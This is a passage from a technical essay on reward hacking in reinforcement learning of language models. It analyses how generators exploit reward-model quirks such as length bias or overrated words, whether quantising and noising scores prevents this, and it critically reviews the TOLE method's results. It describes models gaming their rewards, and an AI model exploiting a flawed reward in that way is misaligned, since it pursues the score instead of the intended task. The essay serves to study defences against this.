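More recent experiments compare coarse and continuous rewards directly. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to respond with empathy, using a 72-billion-parameter reward model that had learned to favour long answers. When trained on the raw score, the chatbot began to exploit it after about 3,000 samples, and its answers quickly became longer.

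Zhang and colleagues then had the reward model estimate the probability that each answer was better than a fixed reference answer. Using that probability as the reward delayed the exploitation until about 4,000 samples. A binary reward, which records only whether the answer was better, delayed exploitation compared with a continuous one, but they don't report that it prevented exploitation altogether. Any remaining exploitation likely occurred because extra length could still make an answer count as better than the reference and so earn the full reward.

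Di and colleagues tested their 11 levels by training the second model on wrong solutions from different versions of the generator. Before this training, the second model averaged 33.3 on five maths benchmarks. Its average rose to 34.5 when the generator's reward used levels, but fell to 32.3 when the reward used raw scores or left out the reward model. They attribute the difference between levels and raw scores to exploitation late in the generator's training. This evidence is indirect because the benchmarks measure the second model's maths, not exploitation.

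In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a text gets a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicts a set of retrieved documents and 0 if anything does. This binary reward reduced false statements more than continuous factuality scores did, and it did less damage to the generator's other abilities. The paper's explanation is that a binary reward gives no partial credit for changes of style. The rule is stricter than an ordinary threshold, though, because a single contradiction loses the whole reward.

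Coarse rewards also discard real differences in quality. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this effect on a task in which a model draws a box around an object in a picture. The score is the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, from 0 to 1. This score is exact and has no learned quirks to exploit, so a threshold can only lose information. All boxes that pass the threshold earn the same reward, however good they are. A model trained with a threshold of 0.5 reached an overlap of 0.9 on 2% of pictures, compared with 24% for a model trained with a threshold of 0.75 and 39% for one trained on the full score.

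### Errors that cross a boundary

Quantising the scores removes any classifier error that doesn't move a text into a different level. When training with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, two texts with the same reward keep the relative frequency they had in the reference model. In the earlier example, an undeserved bonus of 0.2 for "wonderful" could raise the share of reviews containing the word from 1% to 36%. If the bonus never moves a review into a higher level, the share stays at 1%.

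But a bonus sometimes moves a review into a higher level. Suppose the word adds only 0.04, the threshold is 0.5, and the reviews' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The word then lifts 4% of reviews over the threshold, and each gains a full point of reward, so the average gain is 0.04, the same as before quantising. If the scores cluster around 0.2 and 0.9 instead, hardly any reviews are close enough to cross the threshold, and the bonus almost disappears. Quantising therefore protects best when few texts score near a boundary, which is why Viswanathan and colleagues set their boundaries according to how uncertain each score is.

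Quantising can enlarge an error when two scores fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. In an example from Di and colleagues' paper, the reward model gave a correct solution 3.21 and a wrong but plausible one 3.34, so they were already in the wrong order. On the paper's scale of 11 values, these scores round to 3 and 3.5, which widens the gap from 0.13 to 0.5.

Large errors survive quantising because a bad text with a high score still lands above the threshold. Suppose "Wonderful wonderful wonderful wonderful" scores 0.99 and is grouped with three good reviews at 0.97, 0.94 and 0.90. With raw scores, the repetitive text has the highest advantage, +1.18. With a threshold at 0.5, all four texts tie and the generator learns nothing from them. If a poor review at 0.40 replaces one of the good ones, the repetitive text gets +0.58, the same as the two remaining good reviews. Quantising removes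 its lead over the good reviews, but training still makes it more likely.

In Pang and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, quantising the scores with a threshold at the classifier's cut-off between valid and invalid would have given the full reward to every invalid grid ending in 7 that the classifier accepted.

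## What does adding noise to the scores do?

Adding fresh random noise that averages zero to every score does not change a text's average reward. Noise alone therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, and habits that the classifier overrates still earn extra reward. Noise can affect a particular training run, because each run uses a limited number of samples.

### Why the best policy stays the same

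Let the noise ε have a mean of zero and be independent of the text. Then

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \varepsilon \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid x,y] = r(x,y)$$

$$\tilde J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid x,y] = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = J(\theta)$$

The first line shows that a text's average noisy reward is its raw score. The second shows that the generator's expected reward is the same with or without noise, for any weights θ. Training on noisy scores therefore has the same optimum and the same average gradient as training on raw ones. Adding a KL penalty doesn't change this, because the penalty doesn't depend on the noise. Even if the noise were ten times as large as the undeserved bonus of 0.2 for "wonderful", the bonus would still raise the share of reviews containing the word from 1% to 36% at the optimum.

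Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove that zero-mean reward noise leaves the average gradient unchanged in REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. They also work out what happens when the reward has a systematic error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde g - g \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{K}\mathrm{Var}[\tilde g^{(1)}] + \lVert \nabla_\theta B \rVert^2$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the true expected reward, *g̃* is an estimate of it from *K* sampled texts scored with the flawed reward, and *B* is the average undeserved reward the generator receives. More samples shrink the first term towards zero but don't change the second. Fresh noise adds only to the first term, while a classifier's quirk contributes to the second.

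*Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) describes separate tests for these two kinds of error. In one, every query to the reward function gets new Gaussian noise, so the same action earns a different reward each time. In the other, a bump raises the reward in one region of the action space and is identical at every query. The bonus for "wonderful" is such a bump.

Theory also describes where training ends up if it continues indefinitely. The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options and sees a noisy reward for each choice. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, prove that policy-gradient learning reaches the best option despite the noise. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the proof to any constant learning rate, provided that the rewards stay within a bounded range.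 With two options, the average change in the better one's logit (the number that sets its probability) is

$$\eta\,\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta$$

where η is the learning rate, π is the current probability of the better option and Δ is the gap between the two average rewards. The amount of noise doesn't appear. If the options are two equally good reviews and one scores 0.04 higher for saying "wonderful", the learner ends up writing that one every time.

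The theorem doesn't carry over directly to language models, which have far more options than a bandit and use the same weights for all of them. The theorem also assumes that no two options have exactly the same average reward. Quantising the scores deliberately creates such ties, but adding noise to the raw scores doesn't.

### What noise changes in a single run

Noise makes the updates more erratic because a training batch is too small for it to average out completely. The variance it adds is proportional to the square of its standard deviation and inversely proportional to the number of samples, so if the standard deviation doubles, offsetting the added variance takes four times as many samples. Timor and colleagues point out that noisy rewards can still be worth using if they are cheaper, because the savings can go towards more samples, but adding noise deliberately doesn't make rewards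 cheaper.

Noise hides small differences between scores better than large ones. Suppose two reviews have raw scores of 0.93 and 0.91, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If we score each review once, the difference between the noisy scores has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or 0.141. The noise therefore puts the two reviews in the wrong order 44% of the time.

Averaging repeated scores brings the gap back into view. For the gap to equal *z* standard errors, the number of noisy scores needed for each review is

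$$n = 2\left(\frac{z\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 = 2\left(\frac{2 \times 0.1}{0.02}\right)^2 = 200$$

where *z* is 2, a common standard for detection. With 200 scores each, a test at this standard would still miss the gap about half the time. About 400 each would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Gap between raw scores | Chance that one noisy comparison is right | Scores of each text for a gap of two standard errors |
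| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 56% | 200 |
| 0.04 | 61% | 50 |
| 0.10 | 76% | 8 |
| 0.20 | 92% | 2 |

The generator takes a step after each batch without running such a test, so the effect of the gap accumulates while much of the noise cancels. If we add up the differences between paired scores, the total has a 16% chance of favouring the lower-scoring review after 50 pairs and about a 2% chance after 200. In a short run, the generator can therefore avoid learning the classifier's preference by luck, but it may learn an arbitrary preference instead.

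A quirk is also easier to learn than this example suggests, because it appears in many different texts. Scores already vary from one review to another. If their standard deviation is 0.2, detecting a bonus of 0.02 at two standard errors takes 800 reviews with "wonderful" and 800 without. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises this to only 1,000 of each. If one text in a hundred contained the word, a training run of two million texts, like those of Ziegler and colleagues, would supply 20,000 examples, so noise of this size could hardly hide the bonus for long.

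In one experiment, *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added noise to a reward model's continuous scores and found no clear effect on training speed or final performance. This fits the arithmetic above, though the experiment did not measure exploitation.

Noise hides real differences in quality just as well as false ones. In Pang and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, the gap in score between valid and plausible invalid grids was 0.016. With noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting that gap at two standard errors would take more than 300 scores of each kind of grid. The classifier's worst mistakes remain easy to detect, because a bad text at 0.99 almost always outscores an honest but lukewarm one at 0.40 in a single noisy comparison.

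Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether random errors change the speed of learning or its final result. They model GRPO with a grader that passes or fails each answer and sometimes makes a mistake. The result depends on

$$J = \Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{good}) - \Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})$$

A grader that passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones has a *J* of 0.5. In the model, bad answers eventually disappear when *J* is above zero and take over when it is below zero. At exactly zero, the generator learns nothing. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial grading errors while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

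Noise in the scores can slow training considerably. With a perfect grader, the share of bad answers late in training falls in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is training time. If the grader sometimes fails good answers, the share falls only in proportion to 1/*t*. Halving the share then requires doubling the total training time, rather than multiplying it by about 1.4 as with a perfect grader.

This reassuring result applies to random mistakes. In the basic model, every bad answer has the same chance of passing, so the model doesn't describe a classifier that accepts nearly every invalid grid ending in 7.

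Noise can also make a finite training run fail where the exact gradient would have succeeded. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) reports a policy, trained on a control problem, that collapsed when it learned from sampled gradient estimates. A larger batch delayed the collapse, and the exact gradient avoided it. Near the optimum, the noise in the estimates was larger relative to the remaining signal. The noise in that experiment came from sampling, but reward noise adds to the noise in the same estimates. Under GRPO, reward noise also increases the standard deviation that the algorithm divides by, which affects the size of the updates.

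### Redrawing a score inside its level

A different kind of noise does remove the classifier's small preferences. Suppose one level covers scores from 0.90 to 1.00, and we replace every score in it with a random number drawn uniformly from that range. Reviews with raw scores of 0.91 and 0.97 then both receive 0.95 on average. Drawing more samples cannot recover their original order, because the new rewards contain no information about it.

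With added noise, the same two reviews would still receive average rewards of 0.91 and 0.97. A single reward might look equally random under either method, so the difference shows up only in the averages.

Redrawing a score amounts to quantising followed by noise. The reward equals the middle of the level plus a random amount that averages zero:

$$\hat r = m_k + u, \qquad \mathbb{E}[u] = 0$$

where *m*<sub>k</sub> is the midpoint of level *k*. Quantising removes the order within the level, and the noise only spreads the rewards around the midpoint. This is the idea behind the "first quantize, then noise" step in TOLE, by which Li and colleagues aim to scramble the order inside each level while keeping the order between levels.

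Redrawing the noise does not move the boundaries between levels, so a quirk that lifts a review's score over a boundary still raises its reward by the full step, as it does under quantising alone.

### Why quantising has to come before the noise

Reversing the two steps can undo the protection. Take a raw score of 0.93 and add noise drawn evenly from −0.05 to +0.05. The result lies somewhere between 0.88 and 0.98. If we now round to the nearest tenth, everything below 0.95 becomes 0.9 and everything above it becomes 1.0. The part below 0.95 makes up 0.07 of a range of 0.10, so the reward is 0.9 with probability 0.7 and 1.0 with probability 0.3:

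$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 1.0 = 0.93$$

The average reward is the raw score again. The same holds for any score. If the levels are δ apart and a score lies a fraction *f* of the way from level *m* to the next one, noise of width δ makes it round up with probability *f*. The average is then

$$(1-f)\,m + f\,(m+\delta) = m + f\delta$$

which is the original score. If we round first, 0.93 always becomes 0.9, and noise added afterwards averages out to leave 0.9.

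| Raw score | Noise, then rounding: chance of 0.9 | Noise, then rounding: chance of 1.0 | Average reward, noise first | Average reward, rounding first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.91 | 90% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.93 | 70% | 30% | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.94 | 60% | 40% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 0.97 | 30% | 70% | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Engineers use this effect deliberately and call it dithering. Rounding a sound recording to fewer digits produces errors that vary with the music, which listeners hear as distortion. Adding a little noise before rounding turns the distortion into a faint hiss and preserves detail finer than one rounding step. Printers use a similar effect to reproduce a grey photograph in black ink, where the density of the dots gives the average shade.

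Dithering helps audio engineers keep fine detail when they quantise a signal, but in reward training that detail includes the small preferences that quantising is supposed to remove, so dithering works against the defence. Wei and colleagues call their method "reward dithering", but they apply it to rewards that are already discrete, so it can't restore detail that those rewards never had.

The amount of noise matters too. With steps of 0.1, noise of width 0.02 affects only scores within 0.01 of a boundary. Scores of 0.91 and 0.93 would still both become 0.9, but the jump at 0.95 would become a steep slope. With Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is at least half a step (0.05 here), the average rounded score is within 0.001 of the raw score.

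A reward can therefore take only a few values and still preserve the full score on average. Suppose a training system gives each review a reward of 1 with probability equal to the classifier's score, and 0 otherwise. A review that scores 0.95 still gets a higher average reward than one that scores 0.91. The same can happen without added noise if the classifier is a language model that samples a whole-number grade. If a slightly more appealing text is slightly more likely to get a 9 instead of an 8, its average grade is slightly higher too.

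### The comparison with reused test sets

Rounding and noise have a proven use in a related problem, protecting a test set that people consult many times. In a machine-learning competition, for example, entrants submit predictions, see their score on a hidden set of labels, and try again. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how an entrant could cheat by submitting many sets of random guesses, keeping those that score better than chance, and combining them by majority vote. The combined entry scores well on the hidden labels but does no better than chance on new data.

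The competition platform Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was far too fine to prevent this. With 4,000 hidden labels, even steps of about 0.016 would not stop the attack. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a new rounded score only when an entry beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. One version sets the margin at about one standard error, so an entrant learns little from chance fluctuations. Blum and Hardt prove a limit on the resulting error that grows very slowly with the number of entries. When they used the Ladder to rerun a real competition with 1,785 usable submissions, the rankings hardly changed.

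*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm that compares a statistic's value on the training data with its value on held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the held-out value with noise added.

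The test used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, all with random labels, so no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. An analyst who used the held-out data both to choose 500 variables and to check the final classifier would have reported over 63%. With the protected version, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

Reward training is similar in that a generator is also scored repeatedly and adapts to the scores, but both proofs assume that the held-out examples are an independent random sample from the population of interest. Under that assumption, the score for any entry chosen in advance is right on average, and the risk is that people fit their entries to chance features of the particular sample. Limiting how much each score reveals prevents this.

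A classifier's quirks persist from one batch of texts to the next. A new batch of reviews containing "wonderful" would get the same bonus, and a new batch of invalid grids ending in 7 would pass as the old ones did. Some quirks come from the classifier's limited training sample, but by the time the generator uses the classifier, they are fixed in its weights and affect every text it scores.

Dwork and colleagues' algorithm also limits use of the protected test set. It stops answering queries after detecting a set number of discrepancies, whereas a reward classifier keeps scoring texts until training ends.

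## How well does quantising followed by noise work?

The main test of quantising followed by noise comes from Li and colleagues, who published a method called TOLE in 2024. In their tests, TOLE beat PPO and Quark on every measure of sentiment accuracy and toxicity, and avoided the losses that came with raw scores. But TOLE also differs from PPO and Quark in ways unrelated to quantising or noise, and the tests didn't include a version that quantises without adding noise.

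### How TOLE trains the generator

TOLE starts with a generator, a reference model, an attribute classifier and an empty data pool. In each cycle, the generator continues a set of prompts, the classifier scores every token, TOLE quantises the scores and adds noise, and the generator learns from the result.

A token's reward depends on how much it changes the classifier's probability of the target attribute. Li and colleagues arrive at this from Bayes' rule. A generator that wrote only text with attribute *c* would choose its next token with probability

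$$P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, c) \propto \frac{P(c \mid y_{\le i})}{P(c \mid y_{<i})}\, P(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

The last factor is the token's ordinary probability. The fraction compares the classifier's estimate just after the token with its estimate just before. If a text is already clearly positive, adding a neutral word leaves the fraction at about 1, so that word should get no extra credit.

TOLE's reward uses the difference between the two estimates instead of their ratio. A token that raises the probability of "positive" from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore gets the same reward as one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.51, although the formula would double the first token's probability and raise the second's by only 2%.

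Rewarding the change in probability offers some protection against repetition. Suppose the first "wonderful" in a review raises the probability of "positive" from 0.50 to 0.95, which earns it a reward of 0.61. A second "wonderful" can raise the probability by at most 0.05, so it earns no more than 0.51, barely above the 0.50 that a token gets for changing nothing. A score for the whole review would reward both words equally.

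The drawback is that each token gets credit only for its immediate effect. In "The room was small but spotless", "small" sets up the contrast, but TOLE's published update gives it none of the later reward for "spotless".

TOLE stores every scored token in the data pool, together with the text before it, and deletes the token after a set number of training episodes, called its lifetime. Reusing tokens saves computation, but older tokens came from an earlier version of the generator, and the published update does not correct for this mismatch. A short lifetime keeps the mismatch small.

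TOLE then sorts the rewards in the pool into *q* quantiles. Suppose there are five, with boundaries at 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53, and that the rewards in the pool run from 0.30 to 0.73. The example sentence might then produce these levels:

| Token | Probability of "positive" | Reward | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| small | falls from 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.45 | bottom (0.30 to 0.48) |
| but | stays at 0.3 | 0.50 | middle (0.49 to 0.51) |
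| spotless | rises from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.62 | top (0.53 to 0.73) |
| clean, in place of "spotless" | rises from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 | top (0.53 to 0.73) |

Most words hardly affect a sentence's sentiment, so rewards probably cluster around 0.50. This would make the middle levels narrow and the outer ones wide, as in the example.

Finally, TOLE replaces each reward with a random value that is meant to stay inside the same level. "Spotless" and "clean" would then both earn about 0.63 on average, so training would not favour either, and "small" would still earn less. The order of the two steps matters because noise added before quantising can restore the differences that quantising removes.

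The generator learns from the new rewards through the update

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{t+1} \mid y_{\le t}) + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{H} + \beta\,\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}\Big]$$

The first term is the policy gradient, with the noisy reward as the multiplier. The second is the entropy bonus, and the third is the KL penalty, which compares the generator with the reference model at each token. The printed plus sign in front of β must be a mistake unless β is negative, because a positive β would reward the generator for moving away from the reference model.

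Li and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 0.2 for both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. A heavier KL penalty made the text more fluent and slightly less accurate in sentiment. A larger entropy bonus slightly raised accuracy and diversity, but it mattered less than the KL penalty.

### Several attributes at once

TOLE controls several attributes at once by combining the rewards from one classifier per attribute. A small network, the weigher, uses the generator's internal state at each token to set each classifier's weight for that token. Li and colleagues tested TOLE on generating restaurant reviews with a given sentiment and cuisine. Its average accuracy over the two attributes was 88.8%, compared with 79.9% for the best competing method.

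The weigher raised TOLE's average accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, although the results table implies 14.1. The table gives an average of 74.7% without the weigher, but the two accuracies in that row, 93.68% and 78.72%, average 86.2%. The printed figure matches the average for another method, Tailor, so it is probably a copying error.

The reviews were less fluent than those of the best competing method, with a perplexity of 38.6 against 21.8. One published example from the fully trained model includes the phrase "your face tremb for making a burrito place".

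### An error in the noise formula

The formula that Li and colleagues give for the noise doesn't keep a reward inside its level. For a reward *r* in a level that runs from *q*<sub>i</sub> to *q*<sub>i+1</sub>, the new reward is

$$\hat r = q_i + (q_{i+1} - q_i)\,\epsilon(r - q_i), \qquad \epsilon(z) \in (z-1,\; z+1)$$

where ε is random noise, clipped to the range on the right.

Take a level from 0.5 to 0.6 and a reward of 0.53. The reward is 0.03 above the bottom of the level, so the noise can lie anywhere from −0.97 to 1.03. Multiplying by the level's width of 0.1 and adding 0.5 gives

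$$0.5 + 0.1 \times (-0.97) = 0.403 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1.03 = 0.603$$

The new reward can therefore fall almost a full level too low.

The problem is worse in wide levels. In the hotel example, "spotless" had a reward of 0.62 in a top level running from 0.53 to 0.73. The formula could change that to anything from 0.35 to 0.75. At 0.35 it would be in the bottom level, with less reward than "small" had before the noise.

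The paper also describes ε as Gaussian without making clear whether the noise is centred on zero or on the value in brackets. The choice affects whether the original ranking is preserved. The table compares the average results for two rewards in the level from 0.5 to 0.6.

| How the new reward is drawn | Average for 0.53 | Average for 0.59 | Range for 0.53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula, noise centred on *r* − *q*<sub>i</sub> | 0.503 | 0.509 | 0.403 to 0.603 |
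| Formula, noise centred on zero | about 0.50 | about 0.50 | 0.403 to 0.603 |
| Evenly within the level | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

Noise centred on *r* − *q*<sub>i</sub> shrinks the gap between the two rewards from 0.06 to 0.006, so the generator could still learn the classifier's preference, but more slowly. Centring the noise on zero almost removes the preference, but about half of the new rewards then fall below the level they belong to.

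Drawing ε evenly between 0 and 1 would fix both problems. Even with the error in the printed formula, the average reward is higher for a higher level than for a lower one, so the method could work, but it would add more randomness than the text describes.

The code could show which version produced the results. In *Source code of "Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation"* (2024), Li, Wei and colleagues released the code for the sentiment experiments and promised the code for the two-attribute experiments later. The instructions cover training a classifier on SST-5 and then running the token-level reinforcement learning, but they don't explain the noise. The example command sets the starting sentiment, the target sentiment and the classifier, but not the number of quantiles or the amount of noise.

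### Sentiment results

Li and colleagues tested sentiment control with GPT-2 large on 10,000 prompts from web pages, of which 5,000 were neutral, 2,500 negative and 2,500 positive. A DistilBERT classifier trained on SST-2 scored the output. Lu and colleagues had used the same classifier for both reward and evaluation, whereas TOLE's reward came from a separate classifier trained on film reviews that overlap with those in SST-2.

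This table sets the figures from the two papers side by side. "Lu" and "Li" show which paper each figure comes from.

| Measure | PPO (Lu) | PPO (Li) | Quark (Lu) | Quark (Li) | TOLE (Li) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive text from negative prompts | 43.13% | 43.13% | 46.55% | 47.32% | 69.36% |
| Positive text from neutral prompts | 94.10% | 94.10% | 95.00% | 95.50% | 97.16% |
| Negative text from positive prompts | 67.78% | 68.12% | 72.50% | 70.50% | 72.81% |
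| Negative text from neutral prompts | 96.35% | 94.95% | 97.25% | 96.65% | 98.02% |
| Perplexity | 15.2 to 15.5 | 18.3 | 14.5 to 14.7 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| dist-3 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

TOLE's advantage over Quark is uneven. It turned negative prompts into positive text 22 percentage points more often than Quark did. In turning positive prompts into negative text, it led by 2.3 points, or by 0.3 if we use the figure from Quark's own paper. A defence that generally improved training should help in both directions, and Li and colleagues don't explain why the large gain appears in only one.

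The first two PPO figures are identical in both papers to two decimal places. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to match so closely, so Li and colleagues probably took these figures from the Quark paper, although they write that they implemented PPO themselves. If so, the comparison favoured PPO, because the Quark paper's PPO generator had trained on the judge's own scores. TOLE did not have that advantage and still beat PPO by 26 points on negative prompts.

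The other PPO figures differ between the papers, so the row in the TOLE paper may mix results from two generators. This makes it risky to compare PPO's accuracy with its perplexity or diversity.

TOLE also trained much less of the model than PPO and Quark, which updated every weight in GPT-2. It kept those weights fixed and trained only a small prompt, a set of learned vectors that steers the generator. A small prompt may limit how far the generator can move towards strange text, which could reduce exploitation whether or not the rewards are quantised.

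### Toxicity results

Both papers measured toxicity with Perspective, but only Lu and colleagues also used it as the reward. TOLE instead used a classifier trained on competition data.

| Measure | PPO (Lu) | PPO (Li) | Quark (Lu) | Quark (Li) | TOLE (Li) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average worst-case toxicity, standard prompts | 0.218 | 0.288 | 0.196 | 0.237 | 0.206 |
| At least one toxic text in 25, standard prompts | 4.4% | 13.0% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 10.5% |
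| Average worst-case toxicity, creative-writing prompts | 0.234 | 0.291 | 0.193 | 0.268 | 0.223 |
| At least one toxic text in 25, creative-writing prompts | 4.8% | 13.2% | 1.8% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Perplexity, standard prompts | 14.3 | 18.2 | 12.5 | 17.2 | 15.5 |
| dist-3, standard prompts | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

In the TOLE paper, TOLE had the lowest toxicity of these three methods on both sets of prompts, and also the lowest perplexity. But Quark's original figures are better than TOLE's on every row.

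The most likely reason is that the original Quark trained on the judge's scores. If Li and colleagues trained their version of Quark on the competition data instead, the change in classifier may explain much of the rise from 3.5% to 11.8% in prompts that produced a toxic text. PPO's figure rose by about the same factor. The change in classifier would then have mattered far more than the choice between Quark and TOLE, which differed by 1.3 percentage points.

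Unannounced changes to Perspective could also have contributed. The TOLE paper exactly repeats the older figures for untrained GPT-2 and several other methods, so its table may combine scores from different versions of Perspective.

At least one part of that table looks wrong, because it gives prompt-tuning and DisCup the same two toxicity figures on creative-writing prompts, 0.442 and 0.363. Lu and colleagues had reported the same figures for a third method, DAPT, which trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic text. The error doesn't affect the rows for Quark or TOLE, but it is another reason not to rely on small differences in the table.

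### Human ratings

Li and colleagues asked five students to rate texts from 0 to 10. TOLE's texts scored slightly higher than Quark's on the target attribute and about the same on everything else.

| Rating | Quark, sentiment | TOLE, sentiment | Quark, toxicity | TOLE, toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the intended sentiment, or is not toxic | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Fits the prompt | 6.6 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
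| Fluent | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The sentiment test used five texts for each of 100 prompts. If the students' average ratings of individual texts had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 0.13, even if all 500 texts counted as independent. A lead of 0.2 could then easily be chance. The paper gives no measure of this uncertainty. The students didn't rate PPO's texts.

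The ratings make it unlikely that TOLE raised the judge's score by writing obvious nonsense. If it had, the students would probably have rated its text less fluent than Quark's.

The raters might not have noticed repeated phrasing, because a rater who sees one text at a time can't tell how often a phrase recurs. The paper prints five sentiment examples from a partly trained TOLE generator, and four contain a new sentence starting with "We", such as "We are blessed with great leaders in our country". Each sentence is acceptable by itself. Five examples are too few to establish a pattern, and Quark's examples also use "we" several times.

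### Which part of the method helps?

The comparisons with PPO and Quark can't separate the effect of quantising and noise from that of token-level rewards. Experiments that change one part of TOLE at a time are more informative. Li and colleagues ran two of the three needed to separate the effect of quantising from that of noise.

| Version of TOLE | Quantising | Noise | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
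| Raw scores | no | no | accuracy and diversity fell during training |
| Noise only | no | yes | results depended heavily on the amount of noise |
| Quantising only | yes | no | not tested |
| Full method | yes | yes | higher accuracy and diversity, with a slower start |

The run with raw scores gives the best evidence that the defence works. It kept the token-level rewards and removed only the quantising and noise, and its accuracy fell according to a judge other than the reward classifier, as would happen if the generator were exploiting that classifier. But the paper doesn't report whether the reward kept rising as accuracy fell. If the reward fell too, the cause may have been unstable training instead.

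This comparison is the only evidence that the defence increases diversity, and Li and colleagues present it only as curves in a figure. In the results tables, TOLE shows no gain over Quark. Its dist-3 is the same on sentiment (0.75) and slightly lower on toxicity with standard prompts (0.80 against 0.81). The defence may therefore prevent a loss of diversity in TOLE's text without making it more varied than text from other methods.

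Li and colleagues say the noise helped the generator to generalise. This is questionable, because noise added after quantising leaves the average rewards unchanged and only makes the updates more erratic. Quantising alone might have worked as well or better.

Noise could still help in a way that the averages don't capture. TOLE trains on the same token in several episodes, and if it draws new noise each time, the token's reward varies between episodes. This might stop the generator from fitting a few lucky samples too closely. A run with quantising but no noise would test this directly.

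The experiment with noise alone is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues found that training stayed stable with the quantile boundaries in place, even when the noise's standard deviation was large, but became sensitive to the standard deviation when they removed the boundaries. They conclude that quantising makes training more stable.

But the boundaries also limit the noise. In a level 0.1 wide, the printed formula keeps every new reward within about 0.11 of the bottom of the level, whatever the standard deviation. Without boundaries, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would swamp the differences between token rewards, which all lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The full method may have been stable because much less noise reached its rewards. A fairer test would match the amount of noise that reaches the rewards with and without boundaries.

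The generator reached similar final performance with three, five, seven or nine quantiles, but got there slightly faster with five or seven. Li and colleagues suggest that three quantiles blur the order of the rewards, while nine are so narrow that the noise has little effect. The slower training with nine doesn't prove that noise is useful, though, because narrower quantiles also preserve more of the classifier's ranking.

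Token-level rewards clearly sped up training. When Li and colleagues gave every token the score of the whole text, with the same quantising and noise, training took much longer to reach good results. PPO and Quark both used whole-text scores, so some of TOLE's lead over them probably came from its token-level rewards.

### Evidence from other researchers

No independent replication of TOLE appears to have been published, but a test of similar systems suggests how much its results might change. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, reran 12 systems on the same prompts and graded their outputs with the same classifiers. The results differed substantially from those in the original papers and were mostly worse. The study included four of the methods in TOLE's comparisons, but not TOLE or Quark.

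DExperts steers GPT-2 with two extra models, one trained on the wanted kind of text and one on the unwanted kind. Lu and colleagues listed it as reaching the target sentiment on about 95% of neutral prompts. Lorandi and Belz measured 50.4%, no better than chance, although 5,000 of their 7,231 prompts were neutral and came from the same web collection as Lu and colleagues' prompts.

The ranking of methods also depended on which classifier judged the texts. GeDi, another method that steers GPT-2 during generation, reached 95.0% accuracy with the DistilBERT classifier that also judged TOLE, but the same texts reached only 81.0% with a DeBERTa classifier trained on Yelp reviews. Prior CTG, a method that trains a prefix for GPT-2, scored about 92% with both.

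A 14-point change is larger than TOLE's lead over Quark in three of the four sentiment tests, so a different judge could reverse those results. It would be less likely to reverse the 22-point lead on negative prompts.

We also don't know whether TOLE's results carry over to larger models. GPT-2 large has about 774 million parameters, far fewer than current assistants, and Li and colleagues tested no other kind of generator, which they list as a limitation. Later work on larger models has used quantising and noise separately. Viswanathan and colleagues group preference scores into levels. Wei and colleagues add noise to rewards that are already discrete, but they do so to make training smoother rather than to prevent exploitation.

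A stronger generator might also find weaknesses that GPT-2 didn't. Li and colleagues fear that simple classifiers allow shortcuts, so they propose adding more classifiers through the weigher, since a shortcut would then have to satisfy all of them. Their experiments with several attributes measured accuracy, fluency and diversity, but did not test whether extra classifiers make exploitation less likely.

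## Where should the boundaries between score levels lie?

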